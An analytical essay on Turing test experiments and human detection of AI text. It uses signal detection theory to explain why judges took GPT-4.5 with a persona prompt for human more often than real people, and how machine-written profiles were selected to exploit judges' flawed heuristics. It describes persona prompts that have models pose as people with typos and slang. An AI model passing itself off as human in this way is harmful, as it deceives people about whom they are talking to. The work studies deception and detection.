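# When AI is judged more human than people: indistinguishable machines or misled judges?

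## How judges can do worse than guessing

In a Turing test, a person exchanges typed messages with one or more hidden partners and then says who is human. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. He argued that if people cannot reliably tell a machine's conversation from a person's, they have no good grounds for calling only the person intelligent. Machines did badly for most of the time since then. In the Loebner Prize, an annual contest held from 1990 to 2020, programs tried to convince a panel of expert judges that they were human, and none ever passed. Machines have done better since the arrival of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from vast collections of human writing. Researchers now run Turing tests as controlled experiments with hundreds of participants.

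In some of these experiments, judges did worse than guessing. A judge who is shown one person and one machine and cannot tell them apart should pick the person about half the time. But in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges were right in only 27% of games when the machine was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to write like an introverted, slangy young person.

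Scores below one half have at least three possible interpretations. Machines may have become indistinguishable from people, judges may rely on cues that mislead them, or the tests may be weak and the judges careless. A cue is any feature, such as a typo, that a judge treats as a sign of a human or a machine. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about what a score below one half can mean, which can be worked out with very little evidence.

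### Two formats, and what chance means in each

In a three-party test, the judge talks to two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and must pick the person. Jones and Bergen put the two conversations side by side on a split screen and gave the judge five minutes. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which judges pick it as the human, and the judges' accuracy is the remaining share, so a 73% win rate means 27% accuracy. Random guessing would give 50% for both.

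In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single witness and labels it human or machine. The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of games in which judges label a given kind of witness human, calculated separately for machines and people. This format is easier to run than a three-party test. Jones and Bergen (2024) also mention in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* that the outcome of a three-party game depends on how human the human witness happens to seem, a complication the two-party format avoids.

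In a two-party test, judges who can't tell humans from machines can still score well above or below 50% if they habitually give the same answer. In that 2024 study of 500 people, one group played the human witnesses, and the experimenters assigned everyone else at random to question GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s called ELIZA, or a person. Roughly three in four judges therefore faced a machine. A judge who answered "machine" without reading a word would have had about a 75% chance of being right, and one who answered "human" would have had about a 25% chance.

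### From a low score to a detected difference

In a three-party test, habit alone can't make a judge do worse than guessing if the experimenters seat the machine on the left or right at random. Suppose a judge picks the left-hand witness in some share *p* of games, for reasons unrelated to how either witness behaves. The person sits on the left half the time, so the judge is right in *p*/2 of all games by picking left and in (1 − *p*)/2 by picking right. These add up to ½ whatever *p* is, so a judge who always picks left, alternates, or follows a mood will still be right 50% of the time in the long run.

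A guessing judge's percentage of correct answers varies around 50%, and it varies less over more games. Over 100 games, such a judge gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Getting only 27 right would be more than four and a half standard deviations below that average, which would almost never happen by chance. Smaller shortfalls can easily be due to chance. For example, in one of the pairings that Jones and Bergen ran in 2026, with Meta's model LLaMa-3.1, judges were right in 67 of 151 games, or 44%. That is about 1.4 standard deviations below the guessing average, which is too small a gap to support a theory.

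When accuracy is reliably below 50%, the judges' verdicts must be related to who is human, because unrelated verdicts would average 50%. Something that differs between the machine's conversations and the people's, such as wording, timing or choice of topic, must be influencing the judges. Since they are wrong more often than right, they are drawing the wrong conclusion from a real difference.

Suppose someone who knows nothing about either witness waits for the judge's verdict and then picks the other witness. If the judge is right 27% of the time, this person is right 73% of the time. They only reverse the judge's verdicts, so the information that makes 73% possible must already be in those verdicts. A misled judge's verdicts therefore carry information about who is human, even though they usually pick the wrong witness, while a blind judge's verdicts carry none.

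Forensic psychologists rely on the same inference. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) describes how examiners test someone who may be faking memory loss or a sensory deficit. The examinee repeatedly chooses between two answers, one of them correct. People with a genuine impairment guess, and their scores fall within the range of chance. Fakers tend to avoid the correct answer and so score below chance, which requires recognising it. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) reports the case of a theft suspect who seemed to have an intellectual disability and had to say which of two small sets of coins was worth more. He chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone guessing would do that about once in a thousand attempts.

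The faker knows the right answer and avoids it, whereas the judge in a Turing test sincerely believes the wrong one. Below-chance accuracy therefore shows that some difference between human and machine influenced the verdict, but not that the judge knew, at any level, who was human.

Accuracy of exactly 50% would not prove that judges saw no difference between people and machines. Orthey and colleagues note that a substantial proportion of fakers deliberately answer at random and so escape the test. Honest judges can also score at chance if half of them read a cue correctly and half read it backwards, because the results cancel out in the average. For this reason, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of people working with a mixture of human and AI teammates, includes a detection score for each participant as well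 as one for the whole sample.

Judges may also make little use of a difference that is there. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure of encoding, where human and machine texts overlap so closely that there is nothing to find, from a failure of readout, where the difference is present but the judge does not extract it. Its judges read a short story and chose between two written answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a model, with no live conversation. A simple statistical classifier, using features such as punctuation, typos and redundancy, could separate people's answers from GPT-5's with about 92% accuracy. Human judges looking for the human answer did only slightly better than chance. From their score alone, a reader might have concluded that there was almost nothing to detect.

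The same experiments include an unusually clear case of misled judging by a machine. Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge pairs in which it had written one of the answers. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and it relied heavily on length whichever answer it was asked to find. When asked to find the AI's answer, it took length as a sign of AI and scored above chance. When asked to find the human answer in the same pairs, it took length as a sign of a human and scored far below chance.

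### Passing, indistinguishability and misled judging

People often run together three claims about these results, and a score like 27% bears on each of them differently.

Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century an average judge, given five minutes to ask questions, would identify the witnesses correctly no more than 70% of the time. Later writers turned this forecast into a pass mark of deceiving judges 30% of the time. Jones and Bergen call that benchmark arbitrary in their 2024 paper and doubt that Turing meant it as a definition of success. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) considers several stricter marks: 50%, a rate equal to the one at which judges label real people human (66% in that study), or a rate above either of these. These thresholds all concern how often ordinary judges make a mistake in a short conversation, and don't explain why they make it.

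A machine is strictly statistically indistinguishable from people if its output and theirs come from the same distribution. In that case, as Zhao and colleagues put it, no observer could beat chance, however skilled. Every judge in a three-party test would average 50%, even a computer with unlimited transcripts to study. But lay judges might also score 50% because they are not very good at the task. Jones and Bergen write that a machine with a 50% pass rate in a three-party setting is indistinguishable from a human, but that pass rate shows only that it is indistinguishable by those judges.

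Judges are misled when the conversations systematically lead them to the wrong verdicts, which shows up as accuracy reliably below 50%. Such a score more than meets Turing's practical criterion. It also rules out strict indistinguishability for the conversations in that experiment, because if the two sets had been alike, judges could not have been consistently wrong about which was which.

Jones and Bergen grant that if judges pick a machine as the human significantly more often than they pick real people, the machine might, in one sense, have failed a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people differ from each other too. If both witnesses were real people, one may win more often because of personality or manner, and no one would conclude that the winner was not human. They add that their human witnesses might have matched the model if they too had been told to play an introverted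 19-year-old who uses slang.

This reply seems right as far as it goes. The model played one character game after game against a changing crowd of participants, so judges could have been responding to the difference between that character and the average participant. The score doesn't establish a difference between machines and humans in general. But the model would still not be strictly indistinguishable from the participants, because one winning personality repeated over hundreds of games can be told apart from a crowd.

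### Why a high pass rate proves less

This reasoning does not carry over to two-party tests, where a pass rate above 50% does not show that a machine has misled its judges. If trusting judges label 80% of all partners human, whoever they are, then machines pass 80% of the time, and so do people. These judges cannot tell machines from people, and the machines' high pass rate reflects only the judges' tendency to answer "human", which is called response bias.

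Judges can be biased towards either answer. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* they tended towards "machine", perhaps because they assumed that few people were online or because they disliked the idea of being deceived. A later group of undergraduates leaned heavily towards "human". Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in the published version of the 2024 study, report that these students labelled GPT-4o human 77% of the time, but they also labelled real people human 71% of the time, so the first figure alone overstates the machine's success. A three-party test largely avoids the problem, since the judge knows that exactly one witness is human and cannot call both human.

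Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with judgements made under uncertainty, separates detection from bias with a measure called discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"). In this theory, each witness gives the judge an impression somewhere on a scale from very human to very machine-like. Impressions of people form one bell curve on this scale and impressions of machines form another, and the simplest version of the theory assumes the curves are equally wide. Discriminability is the distance from the centre of the human curve to the centre of the machine curve, in standard deviations. In a two-party test, the judge says "machine" when the impression falls beyond a cut-off. A suspicious judge sets the cut-off closer to the human end of the scale than a trusting judge does, but the distance between the curves stays the same.

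To get d′ from a two-party test one needs both rates:

d′ = z(share of machines called machine) − z(share of people called machine)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about +1 and z(16%) is about −1. For the trusting judges above, both shares are 20%, so the two terms cancel and d′ is zero. Judges who labelled 80% of the people and 80% of the machines as machines would also get zero.

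In a three-party test the judge compares two impressions and picks the less machine-like witness as the human. The difference between two independent impressions varies more than a single impression does, by a factor of the square root of 2, and this is where the factor in the next formula comes from:

d′ = √2 × z(accuracy)

The forced-choice calculation in Pallier's *computing discriminability a d and bias with r* reduces to this formula when the judge favours neither side. The formula also matches the values in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)*, which gives 50% correct at a d′ of zero and about 76% at a d′ of 1. Judges who favour one side of the screen will score closer to 50% than their d′ warrants, so the formula understates how much they detect. A side preference cannot make judges who detect no difference appear misled.

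A d′ of zero means judges did not separate machines from humans, and a negative d′ means they separated them with the labels swapped, finding the machines more human than the humans. WISE's *Signal Detection*, a statistics tutorial, measures sensitivity by the absolute value of d′, so −1 reflects as much sensitivity to a difference as +1. Not every measure allows for swapped labels. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) defines "imitation detectability" as the average of the share of people correctly called human and the share of machines correctly called machine, and gives its range as 0.5 to 1.0. On this index, the undergraduates' figures for GPT-4o come to 47%, just below the stated minimum.

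### Two worked examples

In the 2024 two-party study, judges labelled GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people human 67% of the time. They therefore called GPT-4 a machine in 46% of games and people machines in 33%, which gives d′ = z(46%) − z(33%) = −0.10 − (−0.44) ≈ +0.34. Most judges who met GPT-4 took it for a person, but on average the judges were not misled, because they found the machine somewhat more machine-like than the people. If the same d′ held in a three-party test, they would pick the person about 59% of the time.

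Jones and Bergen concluded from GPT-4's 54% pass rate, which does not differ significantly from 50%, that judges were no better than chance at identifying it, and the paper's title makes the claim without qualification. But the paper also reports that people's pass rate was significantly higher than GPT-4's (p = 0.017), and judges with no ability to distinguish the two would have had no reason to treat them differently. "Cannot distinguish" is fair if it means that verdicts on GPT-4 were close to a coin toss, but too strong if it means that judges could not tell GPT-4 from people.

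The second example is the three-party accuracy of 27%. Since z(27%) is −0.61, multiplying by √2 gives a d′ of about −0.87. In a two-party test, judges with that d′ and no bias toward either answer would label the machines human in about 67% of games and the real people human in about 33%. The undergraduates who met GPT-4o had a d′ of only about −0.19, despite the 77% pass rate. That value is close to zero and rests on a difference that Jones and colleagues call slight, so it is weak evidence that the students were misled.

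Zhao and colleagues report a value of −1.11 for GPT-4's backward reading of length. They omit the division by √2 that the forced-choice calculation requires, so their value is about −0.78 on the scale used here, close to that of the human judges who were right 27% of the time.

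## The view that machines now pass as human

Judges in the three-party test picked GPT-4.5 over a real person in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen, the cognitive scientists who ran it, conclude that machines can now pass as human in a short typed conversation. Live Science's *GPT-4.5 is the first AI model to pass an authentic Turing test* quotes Jones as calling the results "pretty strong evidence" that large language models pass.

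Jones and Bergen treat the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a machine can stand in for a real person without the other party noticing. A machine could do that without thinking, and could do so even if a specialist would eventually identify it from many transcripts. The claim is limited to what ordinary people notice in the time they have. Someone deciding whether to trust a stranger online is in much the same position as a judge, and a fraud victim loses as much whether they saw no difference between machine and person or saw one and misread it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a press release about the study, Jones says that people who talk to strangers online "should be much less confident that they know they're talking to a human".

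The three-party format seemed likely to be hard for a machine, because the judge can compare it directly with a real person and doesn't have to rely on a mental picture of how people write. Jones and Bergen cite earlier three-party tests of older language models in which judges spotted the machine more than 90% of the time. Some critics have also argued that Turing's game is unfair to machines, because deceiving the judge is harder than the human witness's task of being honest.

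### Two studies with one design

Jones and Bergen first ran the experiment with 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, who took part for course credit. They then repeated it with 158 paid participants recruited through the research platform Prolific. They preregistered both studies, recording their hypotheses beforehand so that they could not choose them to suit the results.

Each participant played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as a human witness, in random order, so the machines competed against people from the same pool as the judges. In every round the judge wrote first, to both witnesses, and no message could exceed 300 characters. The software delayed each machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that instant answers would not reveal it as a machine. Judges could give a verdict before the five minutes were up and were not told whether they were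 right. A typical conversation had eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes. After exclusions there were 1,023 games to analyse.

Each judge met one machine witness from each of four groups. GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt, which told it to imitate a human character, made up one group by itself, and LLaMa-3.1-405B with the same prompt made up another. No judge therefore met either of them more than once. GPT-4.5's 73% comes from 254 different judges giving one verdict each, so a few gullible people playing repeatedly could not have produced it.

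### The character the models played

Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it would take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also supplied information that a participant would have, such as the game's instructions, recent news, and the pay or the current course schedule, but it didn't tell the model how a person would behave.

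The persona prompt added the introverted, slangy young character who knows internet culture. In the excerpts printed in The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human*, the character types quickly, often misspells words, writes mostly in lowercase with little punctuation, and is blunt. It "would never use a full sentence when a word or two will do". The model is also told not to try very hard to convince anyone, and just to be itself and see what happens. According to The Decoder's summary, the model had to act as though it knew little and was bad at maths.

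This prompt came out of a longer search. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* reports a public online test in which GPT-4, using the best prompt, was labelled human in 49.7% of games. Jones later sought funding to extend that project in *Run a public online Turing Test with a variety of models*, a proposal he posted as camrobjones. He reported that about 2,000 people had played some 6,000 games on the site, and he defended the Turing test as a test of deception, whatever its drawbacks as a test of intelligence. For the three-party test, Jones and Bergen ran an exploratory study with five prompts and seven language models. The best prompt was the persona prompt, and the best models were GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B.

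The best score out of many attempts is usually too high, because the winner will have had some luck. Jones and Bergen avoided this problem by using the exploratory study only to choose the contestants and then measuring them in new games. But their result is still for a contestant chosen because it did well, and a model that nobody has tuned for the task may do much worse.

### Win rates in the two populations

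The table gives the win rates, with the number of games in brackets.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% (107) | 76% (147) | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% (108) | 65% (139) | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% (65) | 42% (76) | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% (53) | 47% (70) | 38% |

Both undergraduates and Prolific workers chose GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt as the human far more often than they chose the real person. LLaMa with the persona prompt won clearly more than half the time among Prolific workers but slightly less than half the time among undergraduates. The persona prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's overall win rate.

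Every model in the table fooled undergraduates less often than it fooled Prolific workers. Jones and Bergen suggest that undergraduates had more common ground with their human witnesses, since they could check whether a witness knew the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus. Undergraduates also asked more questions about logic and maths, while Prolific workers were more likely to ask about emotions or to invite a witness to say something taboo. Their choice of questions does not seem to explain the gap, because undergraduates were more accurate with all but one of the strategies Jones and Bergen compared. Undergraduates still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in more than two games out of three.

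### Why beating people is stronger evidence than tying with them

To meet Turing's criterion, a machine only has to keep judges from reliably identifying the person. On a statistical reading, it passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. Jones and Bergen preregistered as their main hypothesis that the persona models would meet this standard, and both models did so in both populations.

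This criterion treats a failure to find a difference as evidence that there isn't one, but an experiment can also miss a difference because judges guess or there are too few games. LLaMa's 45% among undergraduates shows how loose the criterion can be. With 108 games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 55%, which is compatible with a machine that ties with people or one that loses to them almost two times out of three.

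The results for models without a persona show the same weakness in the criterion. Among Prolific workers, GPT-4.5 without a persona won only 42% of its 76 games, but this was not significantly below half (p = 0.09), so it technically passed there too. If it had won at the same rate over twice as many games, it would have failed (p of about 0.03). Because the criterion gets easier to meet as the experiment gets smaller, meeting it is weak evidence on its own. Jones and Bergen recognise the problem and answer it partly by noting that the same judges reliably spotted ELIZA, which suggests that the test could detect a large difference.

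They also preregistered a stronger hypothesis, that the persona models would win significantly more than half their games. They say that, as far as they know, nobody has proposed this as a requirement for passing. Its advantage is that careless judges make it harder for a machine to succeed, because they pull its win rate towards 50% and it has to do significantly better than that. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won significantly more than half its games in both populations (p < 0.001 each time), and LLaMa did so among Prolific workers but not among undergraduates.

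This evidence counts against the claim that machines have become indistinguishable from people, because judges can be reliably wrong only if there is a difference between the two. It doesn't weaken the claim that machines can substitute for people, since a machine that people prefer to the real person can certainly stand in for one.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes, the length Turing mentioned, may be too short for a judge to identify a machine. Jones and Bergen therefore preregistered a third study with a fifteen-minute limit. The study appears in the journal version of their paper, published in May 2026. Judges could not end a conversation early. The 205 participants, again from Prolific, played 396 games, and the typical conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen gave the persona prompt to GPT-5 instead, alongside LLaMa.

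GPT-5 won 89 of its 150 games, or 59%, and LLaMa won 56%. Neither rate was significantly below half, so both models passed by Turing's criterion. Judges still identified ELIZA as the machine in 83% of games.

It is less certain that GPT-5 did better than the people it faced. If judges had been guessing, a result at least as far from half as 59% would turn up about twice in a hundred experiments of this size (p = 0.023). Researchers who run several tests usually correct for the extra chances of a fluke, and the corrected figure is 0.05, right at the conventional limit. Jones and Bergen call the result marginally significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 51% to 67%, so GPT-5 probably beat people, but the margin could be small or large. The 44% accuracy discussed earlier means that judges picked LLaMa 56% of the time, which is too close to half to count as a win.

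The fall from GPT-4.5's 73% to GPT-5's 59% doesn't establish that more time helps judges spot machines, because the model changed along with the time limit. The persona prompt may suit GPT-5 less well, since Jones and Bergen chose it in an exploratory study in which GPT-4.5 was one of the best performers. The 73% also includes undergraduates, whereas everyone in the longer study came from Prolific, where GPT-4.5's rate was 76%.

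LLaMa allows a fairer comparison, since Jones and Bergen tested the same model with the same persona among Prolific workers both times. Its win rate fell from 65% in five minutes to 56% in fifteen. With samples of this size, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine even if the extra time made no difference. Within the five-minute studies, judges did better against LLaMa in longer games (p = 0.01). This also suggests that time helps, but judges could choose when to stop, and the more careful ones may have talked for longer. In the fifteen-minute study, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Extra time may therefore help judges a little against LLaMa, but nothing here suggests that it brings them close to reliable detection. Jones and Bergen leave open whether conversations of an hour or more would do so.

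### Whether the prompt did the work

A sceptic can argue that the person who wrote the persona prompt passed the test, and that the model only followed instructions. Without the persona, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 36% of its games, and among undergraduates they chose the real person over both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa by a clear margin.

Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs programming or instruction, and that ELIZA also follows instructions that a person wrote. A language model with no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI if the judge asked. Developers could also build the behaviour that the prompt produces into a model by fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples. The model would then need no explicit prompt, and Jones and Bergen see no reason why that should change anyone's conclusion.

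Jones and Bergen concede that the models did not reliably pass with the minimal prompt, even though it told them they were in a Turing test and gave them useful background. They infer that even strong models cannot easily work out for themselves which behaviour will seem human. Bergen says in the UC San Diego release that the models can appear human but are perhaps less able to figure out what that takes.

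The reply answers the objection that a pass does not count if the model was prompted. A person can write a prompt once and a machine can use it in a million conversations, so the need for a prompt should hardly reassure anyone worried about fraud. The reply is weaker as support for the claim that models understand people well enough to imitate them unaided, since the minimal prompt more or less tested that and the results were poor. It is also unclear how far the result depends on this particular wording. Jones and Bergen point to earlier work in which many different prompts did fairly well, but they say that someone still needs to study which features of a prompt make a model seem human.

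### Whether cheap tricks could be enough

A more serious worry is that the prompt told the models to write with typos, slang and missing capitals. These are easy to produce, and judges do not expect them from an AI, so the models may have won on style alone. Jones and Bergen accept that this worry has some merit, since judges often mentioned style when they explained their verdicts.

Their best answer is that the test has three parties, so in every game the judge compares the machine directly with a real person. In a two-party test, a machine only has to seem plausibly human, and a few typos might be enough for that. To win a three-party test, it must seem more human than half of the real people it meets. Jones and Bergen conclude that models might fail for superficial reasons but "cannot succeed on the basis of these tricks alone".

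The argument is strong if the human witnesses can use the same tricks. Participants with five minutes to type will also make mistakes and use slang, and if both witnesses do so, the judge would have to choose between them on some other basis. But if the human witnesses write more carefully than the persona does, a surface trick could help the machine win a direct comparison as easily as it does when a judge assesses one witness alone. To find out which is true, we need to examine the transcripts and the judges' behaviour, not just the format.

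The phrase "more human than half of the real people" also slightly overstates what a win rate shows. LLaMa's 56% could mean that it reliably beats a little over half the participants and reliably loses to the rest. It could equally mean that it wins slightly more often than it loses against every participant.

### What it means to seem more human than a person

Jones and Bergen argue that the Turing test measures how well a witness fits the judge's internal model of a person, or how badly it fits the judge's model of an AI. People also vary in how well they fit these models, so a machine can seem more human than most of them without being human. Bergen says in the UC San Diego release that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, now that knowledge and reasoning no longer distinguish people from machines.

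On this account, the results could change quickly because they depend on what people currently believe about machines and each other. GPT-4.5's 73% measures how well one character matched what American undergraduates and Prolific workers expected at the time. If judges came to expect lowercase and typos from chatbots, the same character might start to lose.

The results from the two populations offer some support for this account. The persona was a young person comfortable online, which matched the undergraduates (average age 21) much more closely than the Prolific workers (average age 39). Yet GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both won more often among the Prolific workers. If judges had been asking which witness resembled the participants, the models should have done better among the undergraduates. The undergraduates may have known better how someone of that age types, or they may simply have been better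 judges. Either way, a machine did not need to resemble the other participants to beat them.

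## The view that judges are misled by their own rules of thumb

If a machine can be judged more human than people without resembling them, the judges' heuristics may be the reason. On this view, judges decide by quick rules that turn a cue into a verdict, and many of these rules are wrong. The view makes three claims. First, machine text still differs from human text in ways that people could notice. Second, judges take some of those differences as evidence for the wrong answer. Third, anyone who knows the judges' rules can tune a machine to seem more human than people do. Accuracy reliably below 50% implies the first two claims, but it doesn't show which cues mislead judges or that anyone could exploit the mistake on purpose.

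The vocabulary of this view comes from the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. *The Brunswik Lens Model*, a paper about deception and autism, explains it with the example of a doctor who must infer an illness from symptoms. Each symptom has a validity, which is how closely it is actually linked to the illness, and a utilisation, which is how much the doctor's diagnosis depends on it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, draws the same distinction for judges of authorship.

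### Profiles from people and from older models

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, measured both quantities for machine text. They used GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predate ChatGPT and are much weaker than current models, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about today's machines. The study is relevant here for its method, which began with an ordinary detection score and ended with an attempt to cause the judges' error deliberately.

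The texts were self-presentations, the short descriptions that Airbnb hosts, freelancers on the site Guru, and users of the dating site OkCupid write about themselves. Jakesch and colleagues trained the models further on tens of thousands of real profiles from these sites and had them write new ones. About 95% of the sentences in the machine profiles did not occur in the training data, so the models were not simply copying real people's words.

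Jakesch and colleagues ran six experiments with 4,600 participants in total. In the three main experiments, each judge read 12 or 16 profiles of 30 to 90 words, half of them written by a machine, and rated each on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". The researchers counted "not sure" as suspicion of AI. They also tried two ways to improve judges' accuracy. Half the judges of dating profiles could earn a $3 bonus, more than double their basic pay, if they got at least 9 of 12 right. Half the judges of freelancers' profiles were told after each rating whether it was correct.

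Neither made a noticeable difference. Accuracy was between 50.3% and 52.2% in every condition and 51.7% overall. Over about 53,000 judgments, the overall result is probably not luck, but it is too close to 50% to be useful in practice. It corresponds to a d′ of about +0.09, so these judges could barely tell the difference and, if anything, leaned very slightly the right way.

### Agreement without accuracy

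The judges agreed with each other slightly more often than they would have by guessing at random. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.07. At that value, two judges would give the same verdict on a profile about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessers with the same overall leaning toward "human" or "AI". Something in the profiles must have influenced the judges in common, but it hardly helped them identify the machines. Jakesch and colleagues inferred that the judges shared rules of thumb and that these rules were flawed.

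Jeffrey Hancock, one of the three, put this more strongly in *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). He said the team was surprised to find that everyone used the same rules and that these were "flawed in the same ways". A kappa of 0.07 supports the weaker claim that judges had some rules in common but that most of any single verdict came from something else.

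Halfway through Jakesch and colleagues' study, judges explained one of their verdicts in their own words. About 40% of the explanations mentioned content, such as family or life experiences, 28% mentioned grammar and 24% mentioned tone. Judges sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same cue. In 7% of explanations they took errors as a sign of a poor machine, and in 5% as a sign of a fallible person.

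People are often wrong about what influenced them, so Jakesch and colleagues used these explanations only for ideas about what to measure. They computed about 180 features of each profile, such as word length and the number of pronouns. For three features that software could not reliably detect, they recruited another 1,300 people to mark which profiles seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. These people did not have to say who had written the profiles.

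### Comparing the cues judges used with the cues that worked

Jakesch and colleagues then used a statistical procedure to cut the list to the 15 most relevant features and fitted two models to them. One model predicted whether a judge would suspect AI, which measures how judges use each cue. The other predicted whether AI had actually written the profile, which measures the cue's validity. If judges read a cue correctly, it has the same direction of effect in both models.

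The table gives ten of the 15 features. Features with an odds ratio above 1 are associated with AI, and those with a ratio below 1 with people. The figures in the first column are all close to 1 partly because single verdicts are noisy, so the direction of each effect is more informative than its size.

| Feature of the profile | Judge suspects AI | AI wrote it | How judges read the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
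| Nonsense | 1.11 | 1.23 | correctly |
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 | correctly |
| Conversational words | 0.95 | 0.90 | correctly |
| Grammatical errors | 1.05 | 0.85 | backwards |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 | backwards |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 | backwards |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 | backwards |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 | as a human sign, with no real link |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 | as a human sign, with no real link |
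| Greater length | 0.90 | 1.08 | as a human sign, with no reliable link |

Judges thought writers who used contractions were more likely to be human, but the machines used contractions more than people did. Judges took long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, though both were more common in the human profiles. They also tended to attribute profiles with grammatical errors to AI, although people made more of these errors.

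Jakesch and colleagues list first-person pronouns and family topics alongside contractions as flawed heuristics, but machines and people used these pronouns and topics about equally often. A judge who relies on family words is therefore not misled by ordinary machine profiles. The rule does no better than chance, and it does harm only by distracting the judge from better evidence. That harm can be considerable, because family words affected verdicts about as much as outright nonsense did.

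In the regression, conversational words were a weak but valid sign of a human writer, while contractions misled judges. The paper's discussion and the Stanford HAI article therefore also need correcting where they say that people wrongly associate informal language with human writers.

Judges therefore took only four of the 15 features as signs of the wrong kind of author. They interpreted three correctly, and the other eight had little or no relation to who wrote the profile, how judges decided, or both. The claim that judges use the difference the wrong way round is too simple for these profiles. Their correct and incorrect interpretations roughly cancelled out, so their accuracy was close to chance instead of below it.

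### Whether the cues were too weak

The rival explanation is that judges had few real differences to detect. Research on lie detection offers some support for this. People are also bad at spotting liars, and researchers long blamed this on false beliefs about how liars behave. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, pooled the evidence using the same lens model. They found that the behaviour people associate with lying overlaps a good deal with the behaviour that actually accompanies it, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 in two of their analyses. They concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong cues, and that accuracy is low mainly because liars and truth-tellers behave so similarly.

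Jakesch and colleagues tested this explanation on their own data. Quality raters marked 13.6% of the machine-written profiles as nonsensical, against 9.6% of the human-written ones, and 12.7% as repetitive, against 7.1%. A rule that labelled a profile as AI whenever at least one of its two or three raters had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the judges who were asked directly who wrote each profile.

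This shows that people could notice a difference that asking them directly about authorship did not reveal. But 58.8% is not much better than chance, and it is probably more than a single judge could have achieved, because the rule pooled the impressions of more than one reader. Both explanations seem to hold for these profiles, since the useful cues were weak and judges mixed them with useless and misleading ones.

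One difference from lie detection is that everyone has a lifetime of experience with liars, but in 2022 few people had read much machine text and then learned what it was. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people got their rules from the media and from other social situations. Such rules can be sensible in the setting where people learned them. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, point out that heuristics sometimes beat complex statistical models in the right environment, but fail when the signals they depend on stop being reliable.

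### Selecting texts to fit the judges' rules

The evidence so far is correlational. Profiles with contractions might be judged human more often because of some other quality they share. Jakesch and colleagues therefore tried to change the verdicts by using the judges' rules of thumb.

They first trained two models to predict judges' verdicts on unseen profiles. One used the 15 features and was 57.6% accurate. The other, a small language model that learned directly from the verdicts without a list of features, was 58.1% accurate. They then had GPT-2 and GPT-3 again write many new profiles. Using the two predictors, alone or in combination, they kept the 20% of profiles that judges seemed most likely to take for human, and drew 100 of them at random for each of the three sites. They mixed these optimised profiles with 100 ordinary machine profiles and 100 human ones, and showed them to at least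 200 new judges per site. They had preregistered two of the three experiments.

The new judges labelled 65.7% of the optimised profiles human, against 51.6% of the ordinary machine profiles and 51.7% of the profiles that people had really written. For freelancers' profiles, the optimised texts reached 71%. The results for the three kinds of profile translate into very different values of d′. It is almost exactly zero for ordinary machine profiles against human ones. For optimised profiles it is

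d′ = z(34.3%) − z(48.3%) ≈ −0.36

In a three-party test, judges with that d′ would pick the person only about 40% of the time.

Good imitation alone does not explain this result. A machine that copied people perfectly would be labelled human as often as people are, which here is about 52% of the time, and the ordinary profiles matched that rate. The optimised profiles came from the same models with the same training, and the only change was which profiles the researchers chose to show. The extra 14 percentage points come from a match between those profiles and the judges' rules, which means an experimenter can predict the judges' error and then produce it.

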